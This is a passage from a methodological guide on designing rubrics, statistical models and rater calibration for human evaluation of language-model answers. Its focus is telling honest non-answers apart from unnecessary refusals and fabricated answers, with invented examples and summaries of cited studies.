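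The order of the thresholds also indicates whether the response options work properly, according to *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies Rasch methods to the evaluation of language models. For instance, if the threshold from 3 to 4 is lower than the one from 2 to 3, a 3 is never the most likely score for any answer.

The basic model gives each rater one severity for all answers. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that this may be unrealistic if a rater is biased for or against particular subjects. A rater who misreads "helpful" can be biased in this way, since she may be strict only with non-answers.

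Treating a misreading as strictness can make a correction harmful. In the invented example, a rater who misreads the criterion gives system A an average of 3.4, while one who reads it as intended gives 4.2. An analyst who concludes that the first rater is 0.8 points too strict might add 0.8 to all her scores. This would correct her average for system A, but her scores for ordinary answers would be too high, and her score for an honest non-answer would be 1.8 instead of 5. Any scores she gave system B would also rise by 0.8 for no reason. The Rasch model corrects scores on a different scale, but it has the same problem if it assigns each rater only one severity.

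The analyst can instead add a term for the rater's reaction to non-answers:

ln[P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ − w × u

Here u is 1 if the rater is scoring an honest non-answer for helpfulness, and 0 otherwise. The number w measures how much more strictly this rater scores non-answers than other raters do. A generally strict rater has a high ρ and a w near 0, while a rater who misreads the criterion may have an ordinary ρ and a high w. If the rater of average severity in the example above has a w of 3, and the reply is a non-answer of the same quality, she is only about 0.08 times as likely to give it a 5 as a 4.

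The extended model still can't detect a misreading that all raters share. If every rater gives honest non-answers low scores, overly strict raters and bad replies explain the data equally well. Analysts usually set the average w to 0, which amounts to assuming that the replies are bad. Accuracy scores could provide a clue, since raters who give a reply 5 for accuracy and 1 for helpfulness evidently don't think it is false. But they may still have good reason to find it unhelpful.

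The model also requires each rater to score enough non-answers. In a study with 170 rated samples, the median in the review by Mei and colleagues, there would be 34 non-answers if they made up a fifth of the samples. If three raters divided these up, each would score about 11, and nobody could tell whether the scores differed because of the raters or because of the replies. Several raters therefore need to score the same non-answers.

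Some Rasch analysts would object to adding the term. *Rating the Raters* explains that in the Rasch tradition, the data must fit the model, and analysts do not adapt the model to the data. An analyst who follows this tradition would fit the basic model, look for ratings far from its predictions, and investigate if one rater's scores for non-answers were much lower than predicted. Both approaches can identify the same rater, but an analyst who adds the term then adjusts the rater's scores, while one who follows the Rasch tradition treats them as unfit for measurement.

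### A Rasch model of a tutoring chatbot

*A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a many-facet Rasch model to ratings of CodeHelp, a chatbot that helps students find errors in their code without revealing the solution. The researchers collected 249 exchanges from a university C++ programming course, each with a different student. Two experts scored every reply on five criteria, giving 2,490 ratings. The researchers then reduced all ratings to yes or no, counting "partial" as no.

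Like the extended model above, their model has a term for the circumstances of a rating. For each criterion, it separately estimates how much more likely a yes is when the student gave the chatbot enough information.

| Criterion | Yes from expert 1 | Yes from expert 2 | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the student's mistake | 53.0% | 51.0% | 1.52 |
| Locates the mistake | 54.2% | 48.2% | 1.55 |
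| Offers relevant guidance | 40.6% | 39.4% | 0.00 |
| Gives accurate guidance | 89.2% | 88.0% | −1.58 |
| Suggests correct next steps | 82.7% | 86.7% | −1.49 |

The experts' estimated severities were −0.036 and +0.036. Where an average rater would have a 50% chance of saying yes, one expert would have about a 51% chance and the other about 49%. Shin and colleagues conclude that there was little systematic difference between the two.

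That holds for their overall severity but not necessarily for each criterion. Expert 1 said yes 6 percentage points more often than expert 2 for locating the mistake and 4 points less often for correct next steps. These differences partly cancel out when each expert's severity is a single number. They may be due to chance, or the experts may have read the two criteria slightly differently. The model has no term for how strictly each expert applied each criterion, and Shin and colleagues suggest adding one in future work.

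The difficulty estimates may be unreliable. Both experts said yes less often when judging whether a reply gave relevant guidance than when judging whether it recognized the mistake, yet guidance has a much lower difficulty estimate. Because both experts scored every reply on every criterion, a Rasch model should put the criteria in roughly the same order as the percentages of yes answers. The conclusion that CodeHelp's main weakness is diagnosing mistakes depends on the estimates, but the percentages suggest that its main weakness is giving relevant guidance.

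Kappa was low to moderate in this study, although the experts' ratings often matched exactly. This can happen when nearly all ratings are the same. Two raters who said yes at random, at the rates in the table, would agree about accurate guidance 80% of the time and about relevant guidance 52% of the time. If the experts had matched on 90% of the replies on each criterion, kappa would be 0.51 for accuracy and 0.79 for relevance. A low kappa alone doesn't prove that raters misread a criterion.

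When students gave enough information, the estimated chance of a yes was 4 to 8 percentage points higher, depending on the criterion. The experts judged only about 5% of the requests to be insufficient, so the estimates are uncertain and the true effect could be zero. The study shows how to include context in a rating model. The researchers left out requests that CodeHelp had flagged as insufficient and not answered, so the study can't show how experts rate a chatbot that declines to answer.

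### Recovering a reading from written explanations

Statistical models can show that a rater treats non-answers differently. They can't show why, but the rater's own explanation might. If the rater who gave the parental-leave reply a 1 writes "She still doesn't know whether she can carry her leave over," the designers can see that the rater scored whether the employee got an answer.

In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a way to turn such explanations into new scores. They collected 589 questions about 78 news articles. Three OpenAI models answered the questions, and people answered some as well. Five crowdworkers from a group of eight judged each answer with the article in front of them. They chose one of four labels for completeness (complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing all information),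 listed the missing sentences and explained their choice.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 the article, the worker's label, the explanation, the list of missing sentences and a rubric. Instead of judging the answer afresh, GPT-4 had to convert the worker's judgement into a score from 0 to 100 by deducting points:

| What the worker's explanation shows | Deduction |
|---|---|
| The answer is complete | 0 |
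| It misses one or more minor details | 5 to 30 |
| It misses a major part | At least 40, and more than 50 if it gives less than half of the correct information |
| It has no correct information, only marginally relevant material | 70 |
| It has no correct information, although the article does | 100 |

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote these deductions after reading 20 of the workers' judgements. Designers who discover a problem after collecting ratings can therefore change the rubric and rescore the old explanations without hiring raters again.

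To test the method, three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the workers' judgements. The table shows how far each method's scores were from the experts' average, in points out of 100. The simplest method gives every label a fixed score of 100, 70, 30 or 0.

| Method | Missing minor | Missing major | All four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score for each label | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 without the rubric | 15.6 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
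| GPT-4 with the rubric | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |

When workers had chosen "missing minor", GPT-4 with the rubric came about twice as close to the experts as the fixed scores did. For "missing major", the fixed scores were slightly closer. The experts differed by 13 to 22 points on those cases, depending on the pair, so their average is an uncertain standard.

GPT-4 sometimes relied too much on the label a worker chose. Two workers complained in almost the same way that an answer could have included more detail, but one labelled the missing information major and the other minor. The experts scored the two judgements 15 points apart (48 and 63), while GPT-4 scored them 35 points apart (40 and 75). Across the full dataset, rescaling left agreement between workers practically unchanged. This isn't a failure, because the researchers wanted to keep real differences of opinion.

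The method would need changes to handle honest non-answers. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't rescale the labels "complete" and "missing all" because explanations for these rarely contained useful detail. Raters who disagree about an honest non-answer are likely to choose these two labels. The rubric also has no rule for an answer that correctly reports a gap in the article. A company could add a rule that gives such an answer full marks if the knowledge base lacks the information, but GPT-4 would have to check this, and a rater who wrote only "not helpful" would give it little information to work with.

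The workers' explanations also show how a fabricated answer can pass. One question was how foreign powers were reacting to an election in Thailand. The article reported only a candidate's worry that coups discourage trade, but the model attributed it to foreign powers. One worker called the answer correct and complete. Another noticed the false attribution and still chose "missing minor", perhaps because the completeness labels didn't cover invented claims. Workers also judged correctness separately, and in the answers they marked incorrect, a model had invented information for an unanswerable question. People can catch fabrications when they have the source, though these judgements don't show what share they caught.

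### Asking for every defensible rating

Designers can also ask raters whether they see more than one reasonable score. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare the usual practice of choosing one rating with a response set, in which the rater marks every rating she considers reasonable. Their earlier framework required someone to decide which interpretations of an instruction were valid, and response sets provide evidence for that decision from the raters themselves.

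For the parental-leave reply, a rater who sees only one meaning of "helpful" might mark just the 5, while one who sees both might mark 1 and 5. The table shows two invented pools that look identical when raters can choose only one score.

| | Every rater accepts both 1 and 5 | Half accept only 1, half accept only 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose 5 when allowed one score | 50% | 50% |
| Mark 5 when allowed several | 100% | 50% |

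This assumes that raters who accept both scores pick one at random. In the first pool, the raters know the word is ambiguous and would probably follow a definition if they had one. In the second, each half may not know the other reading exists. The average is 3 in both pools, so you can see the difference only in the response sets.

Guerdan and colleagues developed the method mainly to choose automated judges. Forced choices can mislead in this task because people and language models may resolve the same ambiguity differently. The judge in the earlier example made no mistakes but scored only 90%, because it matched the human raters on half of the 20 answers with two valid labels. A second judge that shared the raters' habits on those 20 but was plainly wrong on 5 others would score 95%, so a team that chooses by agreement with the raters would pick it over the first.

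The researchers tested their approach on 11 real rating tasks with 9 commercial language models as judges. Judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets, though the gap may be much smaller on other tasks. The experiments measured how well the method selects judges, not how well it detects misread criteria, so using it for honest non-answers still needs testing.

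Response sets take more work, since raters have to consider several scores for each answer. A cautious rater might mark every score from 1 to 5, which gives the designers almost no information. A set also doesn't show which reading led to which score. A rater who marks 1 and 5 could add a few words to each, such as "1 if she needed the rule, 5 if the handbook has none." To limit the work, designers could ask for this only on a small group of replies that includes some honest non-answers.

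Even response sets include only the scores that raters think of. If every rater marks only a 1 for the parental-leave reply, the designers will see no disagreement. To detect a misreading, they would have to score the reply themselves, using the handbook, and compare their score with the raters'.

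## Writing criteria that raters read as intended

Designers who find that raters misread a criterion can rewrite it. Most fixes are simple, but each one takes more rating time or loses some information.

The template rubric in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* shows what can go wrong. It has one scale for helpfulness, with three anchors:

| Score | Anchor, in short |
|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant, wrongly refuses to answer, or contains made-up claims |
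| 3 | Covers part of the question but misses nuance or has the wrong format |
| 5 | Directly answers what the user wanted, in the right format, and is concise |

An honest non-answer fits none of these anchors. It isn't a 1, because it doesn't wrongly refuse, and it isn't a 5, because it doesn't directly answer what the user wanted. The score of 1 also covers both fabricated answers and refusals to answer when the knowledge base contains the answer, so a low average doesn't show whether an assistant invents too much or declines too often.

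### Splitting helpfulness into narrower questions

In the parental-leave case, both raters would probably have answered no if the designers had asked whether the employee got the rule she wanted, and yes if they had asked whether the reply was truthful about the handbook.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend splitting broad criteria into specific ones, for example by asking whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written instead of whether its quality is high. Their experiments measured how consistently people rate similar items and did not test this recommendation.

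*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* turns broad words into concrete checks. A "helpful" support chatbot, for example, might have to respond within five seconds, offer next steps the user can act on and avoid jargon. The requirement to decline when the sources are insufficient comes under "accurate", so a rater has no reason to lower an answer's helpfulness score merely because it honestly declines, though she might lower it if the answer offers no next step.

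Splitting a criterion into separate questions takes more work. A rater who scores 170 replies on three questions makes 510 judgements instead of 170, and the designers have to decide how to combine them. Splitting also doesn't stop a rater's general impression of a reply from affecting every score. The raters studied by Oliveira and colleagues still confused criteria after the researchers simplified the form.

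### Asking first whether the sources contain the answer

To separate honest non-answers from unnecessary refusals, designers can have someone check whether the knowledge base contains the answer before scoring begins.

Trewren, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, used a similar procedure for a teaching tool about patient care around surgery. GPT-4o played the patient or a clinician in five written cases, and four trainee anaesthetists asked it 547 questions. Two assessors then independently reviewed every reply:

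1. Did the model answer? If it declined, was the information really missing from the case description?
2. If it answered, did the answer come from the case description?
3. If it didn't, was the invented detail medically reasonable?

The assessors judged 543 replies (99.3%) appropriate. The other four were unnecessary refusals, including one about the patient's ketone levels. A rater who disliked any non-answer might have scored these four the same as the correct refusals.

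In 79 replies, the model invented a detail, such as having smoked for about 20 years. Trewren and colleagues wanted this, because a patient who can't describe his own habits seems unrealistic, so they did not count these replies as faults. If the model were a staff handbook assistant, all 79 would count as fabricated answers, and the share of appropriate replies would fall to 464 of 547, or 85%. Readers can calculate this second figure because the assessors recorded inventions separately.

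The study doesn't show that this procedure makes raters agree more. It reports no agreement figure for the two assessors and doesn't compare their questions with another rubric. The assessors had also edited the case descriptions, so they knew what was in them.

Other raters would have to look the information up. It takes less work if one person checks each question once and shares the result with all the raters. A team that compares five assistants on 100 questions then needs 100 checks instead of 500. But if the checker misses a rule, every rater will make the same mistake.

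### Writing an anchor for honest non-answers

Designers who prefer a single scale can specify in an anchor how to score an honest non-answer, so that raters don't have to guess what the scale is meant to measure. To measure how well the assistant uses the handbook, they could define a 5 as "answers correctly from the handbook or, if the handbook has no answer, says so". To measure how often employees get their questions settled, they should give honest non-answers a 1.

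*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much such a rule can matter. A user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. One reply asked for the rate, while another assumed 3% and calculated a result. A rubric written by people required the reply to notice the missing rate and not guess, so the first reply won. A rubric written by a language model had criteria for the calculation instead, and an automated judge using it preferred the reply that guessed.

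This kind of anchor gives very different outcomes the same score. If honest non-answers get a 5, the average no longer shows how many employees received an answer.

### Allowing "not applicable" and "cannot judge"

Raters need a "not applicable" option when a question doesn't fit a reply, such as whether the dates are correct when the reply contains none. They need "cannot judge" when the question fits but they lack the information to answer it. Without these options, a rater who has no access to the handbook must still score accuracy, and nobody can later distinguish her guess from a real judgement.

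Ghafouri and colleagues advise designers to offer an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, not to penalise raters for choosing it, and to track how often they do. Frequent use may mean that the criterion is unclear. The researchers did not test this advice with raters of language models, but they cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers.

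Ghafouri and colleagues also give an example of a score that probably meant very little. A user wrote "Hello" and a chatbot offered its help. One person rated this exchange on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the person had no real preference about it.

The main drawback of letting raters skip ratings is missing data. Raters may choose "cannot judge" to avoid rating difficult replies. And if they mark 30 of one assistant's 100 replies as not applicable but only 5 of another's, the two averages cover different sets of questions. Designers should therefore publish the share of skipped ratings next to each average.

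### Replacing fine scales with yes/no checks

On a fine scale, even one rater can apply the same criterion differently from day to day. In another example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a chatbot gave a neutral reply when asked whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. One person rated the reply 87 and later 54. The researchers suggest that it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. They chose examples like this because the scores differed, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

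A yes/no question such as "Does the reply take a position?" leaves less room for misreading. Zhang and colleagues write between 2 and 10 such questions for each rubric, and each question must check only one requirement. "Is the reply accurate and complete?" checks two, so a rater has no correct option for a reply that is accurate but incomplete.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no checks give up nuance in order to be verifiable, and may not suit subjective tasks such as creative writing. Two replies can also pass every check, in which case the checks can't rank them. When this happened with two replies about drinking water, an automated judge broke the tie with a criterion that wasn't in the rubric, and human raters could do the same.

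### What happens when a checklist asks the wrong questions

Yes/no questions help only if they cover what matters. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two people experienced in evaluating language models, who judged 100 randomly chosen pairs of answers using checklists written either by people or by Gemini, Google's language model. A choice counted as correct if it matched the human preference already recorded for the pair. Gemini also judged the pairs with both kinds of checklist.

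| Who judged | With checklists written by people | With checklists written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Human raters using the Gemini-written checklists did only slightly better than guessing, which would give about 50%. With 100 pairs, sampling error could shift each human figure by about 5 to 10 percentage points, much less than the 31-point gap.

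For each prompt, two experts independently wrote a checklist without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists and removed ambiguous or unnecessary items. Five methods of generating checklists automatically covered only 26% to 54% of the items written by people, and more than half of the generated items matched nothing on the human lists.

The experiment compared checklists by different writers, so it can't show how much any single repair contributes. It also had no group that judged without a checklist. The gap may be smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. Each prompt also had its own checklist, which a company with thousands of different questions could hardly afford.

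### Showing borderline examples

A definition rarely settles every case. Trewren and colleagues' assessors had to decide whether details invented by simulated patients were medically reasonable. One patient with a fracture said he had taken no pain relief since his fall, which the assessors accepted as improbable but possible. Another denied having any dental crowns, although the examination notes listed one, and the assessors accepted this because patients forget such things. Other doctors might have rejected either reply.

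If the instructions included these two replies with the decisions and reasons, later assessors would know roughly where "reasonable" ends. Examples of obviously good and bad replies don't show this. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend rubrics with examples, again as advice.

Designers have to agree on the difficult cases before they can write them up as examples. Raters may then rely too much on superficial features of those examples. If every honest non-answer in the instructions is one sentence long, raters may not recognize a longer one. Some designers also have raters discuss examples as a group, which is part of rater calibration.

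### One vague item rewritten

The repairs can be combined. Suppose the handbook assistant's designers start with "How helpful is the reply, from 1 to 5?" They could replace this item with five questions:

1. Does the handbook contain the answer? (Yes, no or cannot judge. One person checks this before anyone sees the reply.)
2. What does the reply do? (It answers, or it declines by stating that there is no answer.)
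3. Is everything in the reply true to the handbook? (Yes, no or cannot judge.)
4. Does the employee get the handbook's answer to her question? (Yes or no.)
5. Does the reply offer a next step that the handbook supports? (Yes, no or not applicable.)

The instructions would also settle three borderline cases:

- "You can't carry leave over" counts as answering, because it claims that a rule exists.
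- A reply that declines and then mentions the notice period for parental leave counts as declining, as long as it doesn't present the notice period as the answer.
- "I found no rule" gets a no on question 3 if the handbook has a rule. The statement may be literally true, but the employee will conclude that no rule exists.

The table applies the questions to three invented replies. The handbook has no rule about carrying leave over, allows one day off for moving house, and names the personnel office as the contact for questions about leave.

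| | Honest non-answer | Unnecessary refusal | Fabricated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's question | Can I carry leave over? | How many days do I get for moving house? | Can I carry leave over? |
| Reply | "The handbook has no rule on this." | "The handbook has no rule on this." | "Yes, up to four weeks. The personnel office can tell you more." |
| 1. Answer in the handbook? | No | Yes | No |
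| 2. What the reply does | Declines | Declines | Answers |
| 3. True to the handbook? | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Employee gets the handbook's answer? | No | No | No |
| 5. Supported next step? | No | No | Yes |

The designers can calculate two figures from these answers. The first is how often employees get an answer. A reply counts if it has a yes on question 4, and none of the three does. The second is how well the assistant uses the handbook. A reply passes if it has a yes on question 3 and, when the handbook contains the answer, a yes on question 4 as well, so only the honest non-answer passes.

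Counting the yes answers to questions 3 to 5 would wrongly score the honest non-answer and the fabricated answer equally, because each has one. Zhang and colleagues saw an automated judge make a similar error when it chose the answer that met four of five requirements but failed an essential one. They suggest marking which requirements are binding or giving them explicit weights. In the handbook rubric, question 3 should be binding.

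Nobody has tested this rubric on raters, and some questions will need more work. For instance, if the handbook answers only half of an employee's question, the designers would have to split the question in two.

### Asking pilot raters what a question means

Designers know what they meant by a question, so they have trouble noticing other readings. Survey researchers address this with cognitive interviewing, in which a few people read a draft question and say aloud what they think it means and how they arrive at an answer. The interviewer may also ask them to rephrase the question or explain why they didn't choose the next score up.

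An interviewer could ask a pilot rater to score the helpfulness of the parental-leave reply and explain her score. The designers would then learn how she interprets "helpfulness" before she has scored hundreds of replies. They can change the wording and test it on new people, since those already interviewed know what the designers are looking for. The test replies should include an honest non-answer, an unnecessary refusal and a fabricated answer, because raters may interpret a question differently only when they score replies like these.

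Interviews can find misreadings that repeated ratings miss. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same reply the same score every time and appear reliable. The most thorough set of checks they suggest includes interviewing 10 to 20 raters and having raters score 20% to 30% of the items again. The full set adds at least 50% to the cost of rating, so interviews alone should cost less.

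A small number of interviews can show that a misreading exists but not what share of raters have it. People may also think more carefully when they have to explain their answers, and a question that works in an interview can still fail when a tired rater is scoring her hundredth reply.

### Criteria that change during grading

Even a well-tested rubric may need to change once raters apply it to real replies. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people revise their criteria while they grade, and called this criteria drift. Grading answers requires criteria, but it also helps people work out what those criteria should be.

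Suppose a designer decides to pass every honest non-answer. After 50 replies, she notices that some only state that there is no rule, while others also tell the employee whom to ask. She starts failing the first kind. Her new criterion may be better, but she has graded an assistant whose replies came up early more leniently than one whose replies came up late.

Zhang and colleagues have experts write rubrics without seeing any answers, so that they don't tailor the criteria to particular ones. This seems to conflict with Shankar and colleagues' finding, which suggests that some criteria become apparent only once people read answers. Designers can find such criteria without tailoring the rubric to the answers being rated if they revise it on a separate set of pilot answers and finalize it before the main rating. Zhang and colleagues take a step in this direction by spot-checking finished rubrics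 against answers they had set aside.

If raters later discover a serious gap in the rubric, the designers should revise it for everyone and have the earlier replies rescored. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend a repeated cycle of collecting some ratings, revising unclear criteria and rating again. If raters wrote explanations, designers may be able to rescore the old judgements with the method Wadhwa and colleagues tested. Recording the rubric version used for each score makes either kind of rescoring easier.

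### Whether narrow questions miss the overall judgement

Users experience an answer as a whole, so a reply can be true, complete and correctly formatted and still annoy them, perhaps because it buries the one useful sentence. A developer who optimizes for five yes/no questions may end up with an assistant that passes them all but that users dislike.

The results from Zhang and colleagues partly counter this objection. Their two raters, using checklists written by people, matched the recorded overall preference in 92% of pairs, so narrow questions can capture most of what decides an overall choice. But those checklists were tailored to each prompt. Complaints about missing detail in the caregiver survey by Huang and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of questions for every reply is likely to miss more.

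Designers can keep one overall question alongside the narrow ones, such as "How satisfied would you be with this reply if you had asked the question?" Ghafouri and colleagues advise giving raters explicit weights for overall judgements, for example by telling them to put accuracy before fluency. Weights make the scores easier to interpret, but the scores then reflect the designers' priorities. A company that wants to know what its employees care about should leave the overall question unweighted.

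The overall question should also go to raters who haven't done the narrow checks, because in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, checking for errors first changed how people scored overall quality. If employees dislike replies that pass all the narrow checks, the designers can read those replies and look for the missing criterion.

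## Training and calibrating raters

Raters may need practice before they apply even a well-written rubric in the same way. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of how handlers rate search dogs, found that a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some raters. The researchers suggest that discussion and examples could help. In rater calibration, raters score the same examples, discuss where they differ and agree on one interpretation of the rubric before the main rating starts.

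### The steps of a calibration

A full calibration has eight steps:

1. The designers choose examples from the whole scale, including honest non-answers, fabricated answers and unnecessary refusals.
2. Each rater scores the examples alone, with the source documents at hand.
3. The designers compare the scores criterion by criterion.
4. Raters explain their reasons wherever their scores differ.
5. The designers decide on a reading and write it into the instructions.
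6. Each rater scores a new set of examples alone.
7. The designers admit the raters who meet a threshold chosen in advance.
8. They check the raters again during the main rating, in case anyone drifts.

Suppose the two raters in the parental-leave case are Ana, who gave the honest non-answer a 5 for helpfulness, and Ben, who gave it a 1. Their company wants to measure how well the assistant uses the handbook. The table shows invented scores for four calibration examples and the reference scores that the designers worked out beforehand using the handbook.

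| Reply | Accuracy: Ana | Accuracy: Ben | Accuracy: reference | Helpfulness: Ana | Helpfulness: Ben | Helpfulness: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You get one day off for moving house." (correct) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| "The handbook has no rule on carrying leave over." (honest non-answer) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| "You can carry over up to four weeks." (fabricated) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
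| "The handbook has no rule on how early to request parental leave." (unnecessary refusal; the rule is eight weeks) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Ana and Ben agree that the honest non-answer is accurate, so their four-point gap on helpfulness must come from interpreting the word differently. On the fabricated answer, they also disagree about accuracy, because Ben didn't look up the rule. If the raters had scored only helpfulness, the designers could not have told these two problems apart.

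Both raters missed that the refusal was unnecessary. Ana looks up any rule that a reply mentions but trusts a reply that says there is no rule, and Ben looks up nothing. Their accuracy scores match, so only comparing them with the reference score reveals the error. Ben's 1 for helpfulness is the intended score, but he gives a 1 to every non-answer.

In the discussion, Ben explains that the employee still doesn't know whether she can carry her leave over. Ana replies that no assistant could have done better with this handbook. Ana's reading fits what the company wants to measure, so the designers adopt it and add two sentences to the instructions:

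- A reply that correctly says the handbook has no rule gets a 5 for helpfulness.
- Search the handbook before you score any reply that says there is no rule.

*Workplace-based assessment*, a study of how raters assess medical trainees, suggests that a major reason rater training often disappoints is that it teaches people to use a form and ignores the ideas about good performance that they already have. Reading the anchors aloud and skipping the discussion would be quicker, but raters might keep those ideas. Ben, for example, might still believe that an answer can't be helpful if it leaves the question open.

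Ana and Ben then score new replies, because scoring the same four again would mainly test their memory. The new set might include a long non-answer about bicycle parking, which the handbook doesn't mention, and a polite refusal to answer a question the handbook does cover. Ben should give the first a 5 and the second a 1.

The threshold should apply separately to non-answers. If only 3 of 30 test replies are honest non-answers, Ben could misjudge all three and still match the reference scores on 90% of the replies. A better test might contain ten honest non-answers and ten unnecessary refusals, and require at least nine correct scores in each group. Ben would fail this test with his old habit of giving every non-answer a 1, and Ana would fail it with her habit of giving every one a 5.

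Designers should also limit how many times a rater can take the test. A rater who has a 30% chance of passing by luck has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

### Frame-of-reference training

This procedure resembles a method from job appraisal, where managers who rate employees may also disagree about what good performance is. Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 to give raters a shared standard. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) describes its stages. Participants learn to use a job description to work out what the job requires. They then rate a fictitious employee, justify their ratings and discuss as a group how these differ from the correct ratings, which the trainer provides.

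An older method, rater error training, warns raters about common biases such as the halo effect. It reduces these biases, but Rosales Sánchez and colleagues note that it can also make ratings less accurate. For example, a rater who has learned to distrust similar scores might give different scores across criteria to a fabricated answer that deserves a 1 on all of them.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. The first was by Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*. The second, by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues give the effect on accuracy as d = 0.83 in the first and d = 0.50 in the second, where

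d = (average accuracy of trained raters − average accuracy of untrained raters) / standard deviation

If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, a d of 0.83 means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters. With a d of 0.50, the figure is about 69%. The smaller estimate is probably more reliable because it draws on more studies, although the two meta-analyses differed in how they measured accuracy.

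#### What "accuracy" meant in these studies

In this research, accuracy usually means closeness to experts' ratings of the same performance. Researchers sometimes call these ratings "true scores", but experts can be wrong or disagree.

Roch and colleagues found that training improves some measures of closeness more than others. Borman's differential accuracy, one of the measures that improved most, is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores on each criterion. The invented example below shows how much the choice of measure can matter.

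| | Experts | Strict rater | Rater who misreads "helpful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ordinary answer 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ordinary answer 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ordinary answer 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest non-answer | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Average distance from the experts | – | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Correlation with the experts | – | 1.00 | 0.24 |

The rater who misreads the criterion is closer to the reference scores on average than the strict rater. A company that admits raters by average distance could therefore accept the one who misreads "helpful" and reject the strict one. Correlation makes the misreading obvious, and the strict rater's scores correlate perfectly with the reference scores.

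It is uncertain how far the results from job appraisal apply to rating language model answers. In the experiments by Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, participants rated an employee after watching a 30-minute video of five working days. Frame-of-reference training is meant partly to help raters organize and recall what they have seen. A rater who scores a chatbot's answer can reread it, so this part of the benefit may be smaller.

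### How much calibrated raters agree

Some teams that evaluate AI systems calibrate their raters, but the raters may still disagree. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues at the software company Salesforce compared automated judges with human raters in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026). They used 209 recorded conversations with a customer-support voice agent, 57 of which they had deliberately damaged.

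Three raters who were new to the product independently scored the same five conversations on eight criteria. They then met with a moderator, discussed their disagreements on each criterion and agreed on how to interpret ambiguous parts of the rubric. The team took informal notes and left the anchors unchanged. The raters then scored the 209 recordings without first doing a test on new examples to check whether the meeting had worked.

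Krippendorff's alpha for the main rating was between −0.15 and 0.08 on all eight criteria, which is about what chance would produce. On speech clarity, one rater averaged 3.74 and another averaged 4.85.

Sayyad and colleagues argue that alpha, like kappa, can be this low without real disagreement if nearly all scores are high. The table shows how well this explanation fits four of the criteria.

| Criterion | Average score | Recordings on which all three raters were within one point | Alpha |
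|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of accents | 4.88 | 88.5% | 0.04 |
| Speech clarity | 4.43 | 50.7% | −0.15 |
| Adapting to the caller's pace | 4.03 | 54.5% | 0.08 |
| Audio quality during interruptions | 3.20 | 17.7% | 0.05 |

The explanation fits the handling of accents, where almost every score was high and raters usually agreed closely. It doesn't fit audio quality during interruptions, where the average score was near the middle of the scale and at least two raters were two or more points apart on more than four-fifths of the recordings.

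Sayyad and colleagues conclude that the raters disagreed about what the rubric meant for two criteria, overall fidelity and adapting to the caller's pace, and they recommend rewriting it. The anchors for pace show how this could happen. An agent gets a 5 if it perfectly matches the caller's pace, and a 3 if it keeps to a fixed pace that is acceptable but doesn't adapt. An agent with a fixed pace could match an average caller perfectly and so qualify for both scores. If the raters settled such cases in their meeting, nobody added the decision to the anchors they used afterwards.

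The raters agreed about obvious faults. When the researchers distorted eight recordings by cutting off the loudest parts, the raters' average score for audio clarity fell by at least one point for each one. On the undistorted conversations, however, their rankings for audio clarity were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.07. Calibration examples that are all clearly good or clearly bad can therefore make raters seem to agree more than they will on ordinary material.

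Five calibration examples is also very few. Sayyad and colleagues estimate that a calibrated rater needs 6 to 8 minutes per conversation. At 7 minutes each, the three raters together spent about 73 hours on the main rating and less than two on the calibration examples. Thirty examples would have taken them about ten and a half hours.

#### Studies with more practice

Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, had two raters with surgical knowledge score remarks that surgeons had made to trainees during operations. The researchers chose 30 examples that included high, middling and low scores on each of six criteria. The raters scored these separately, discussed every difference of two or more points between their scores, and then scored 30 new remarks.

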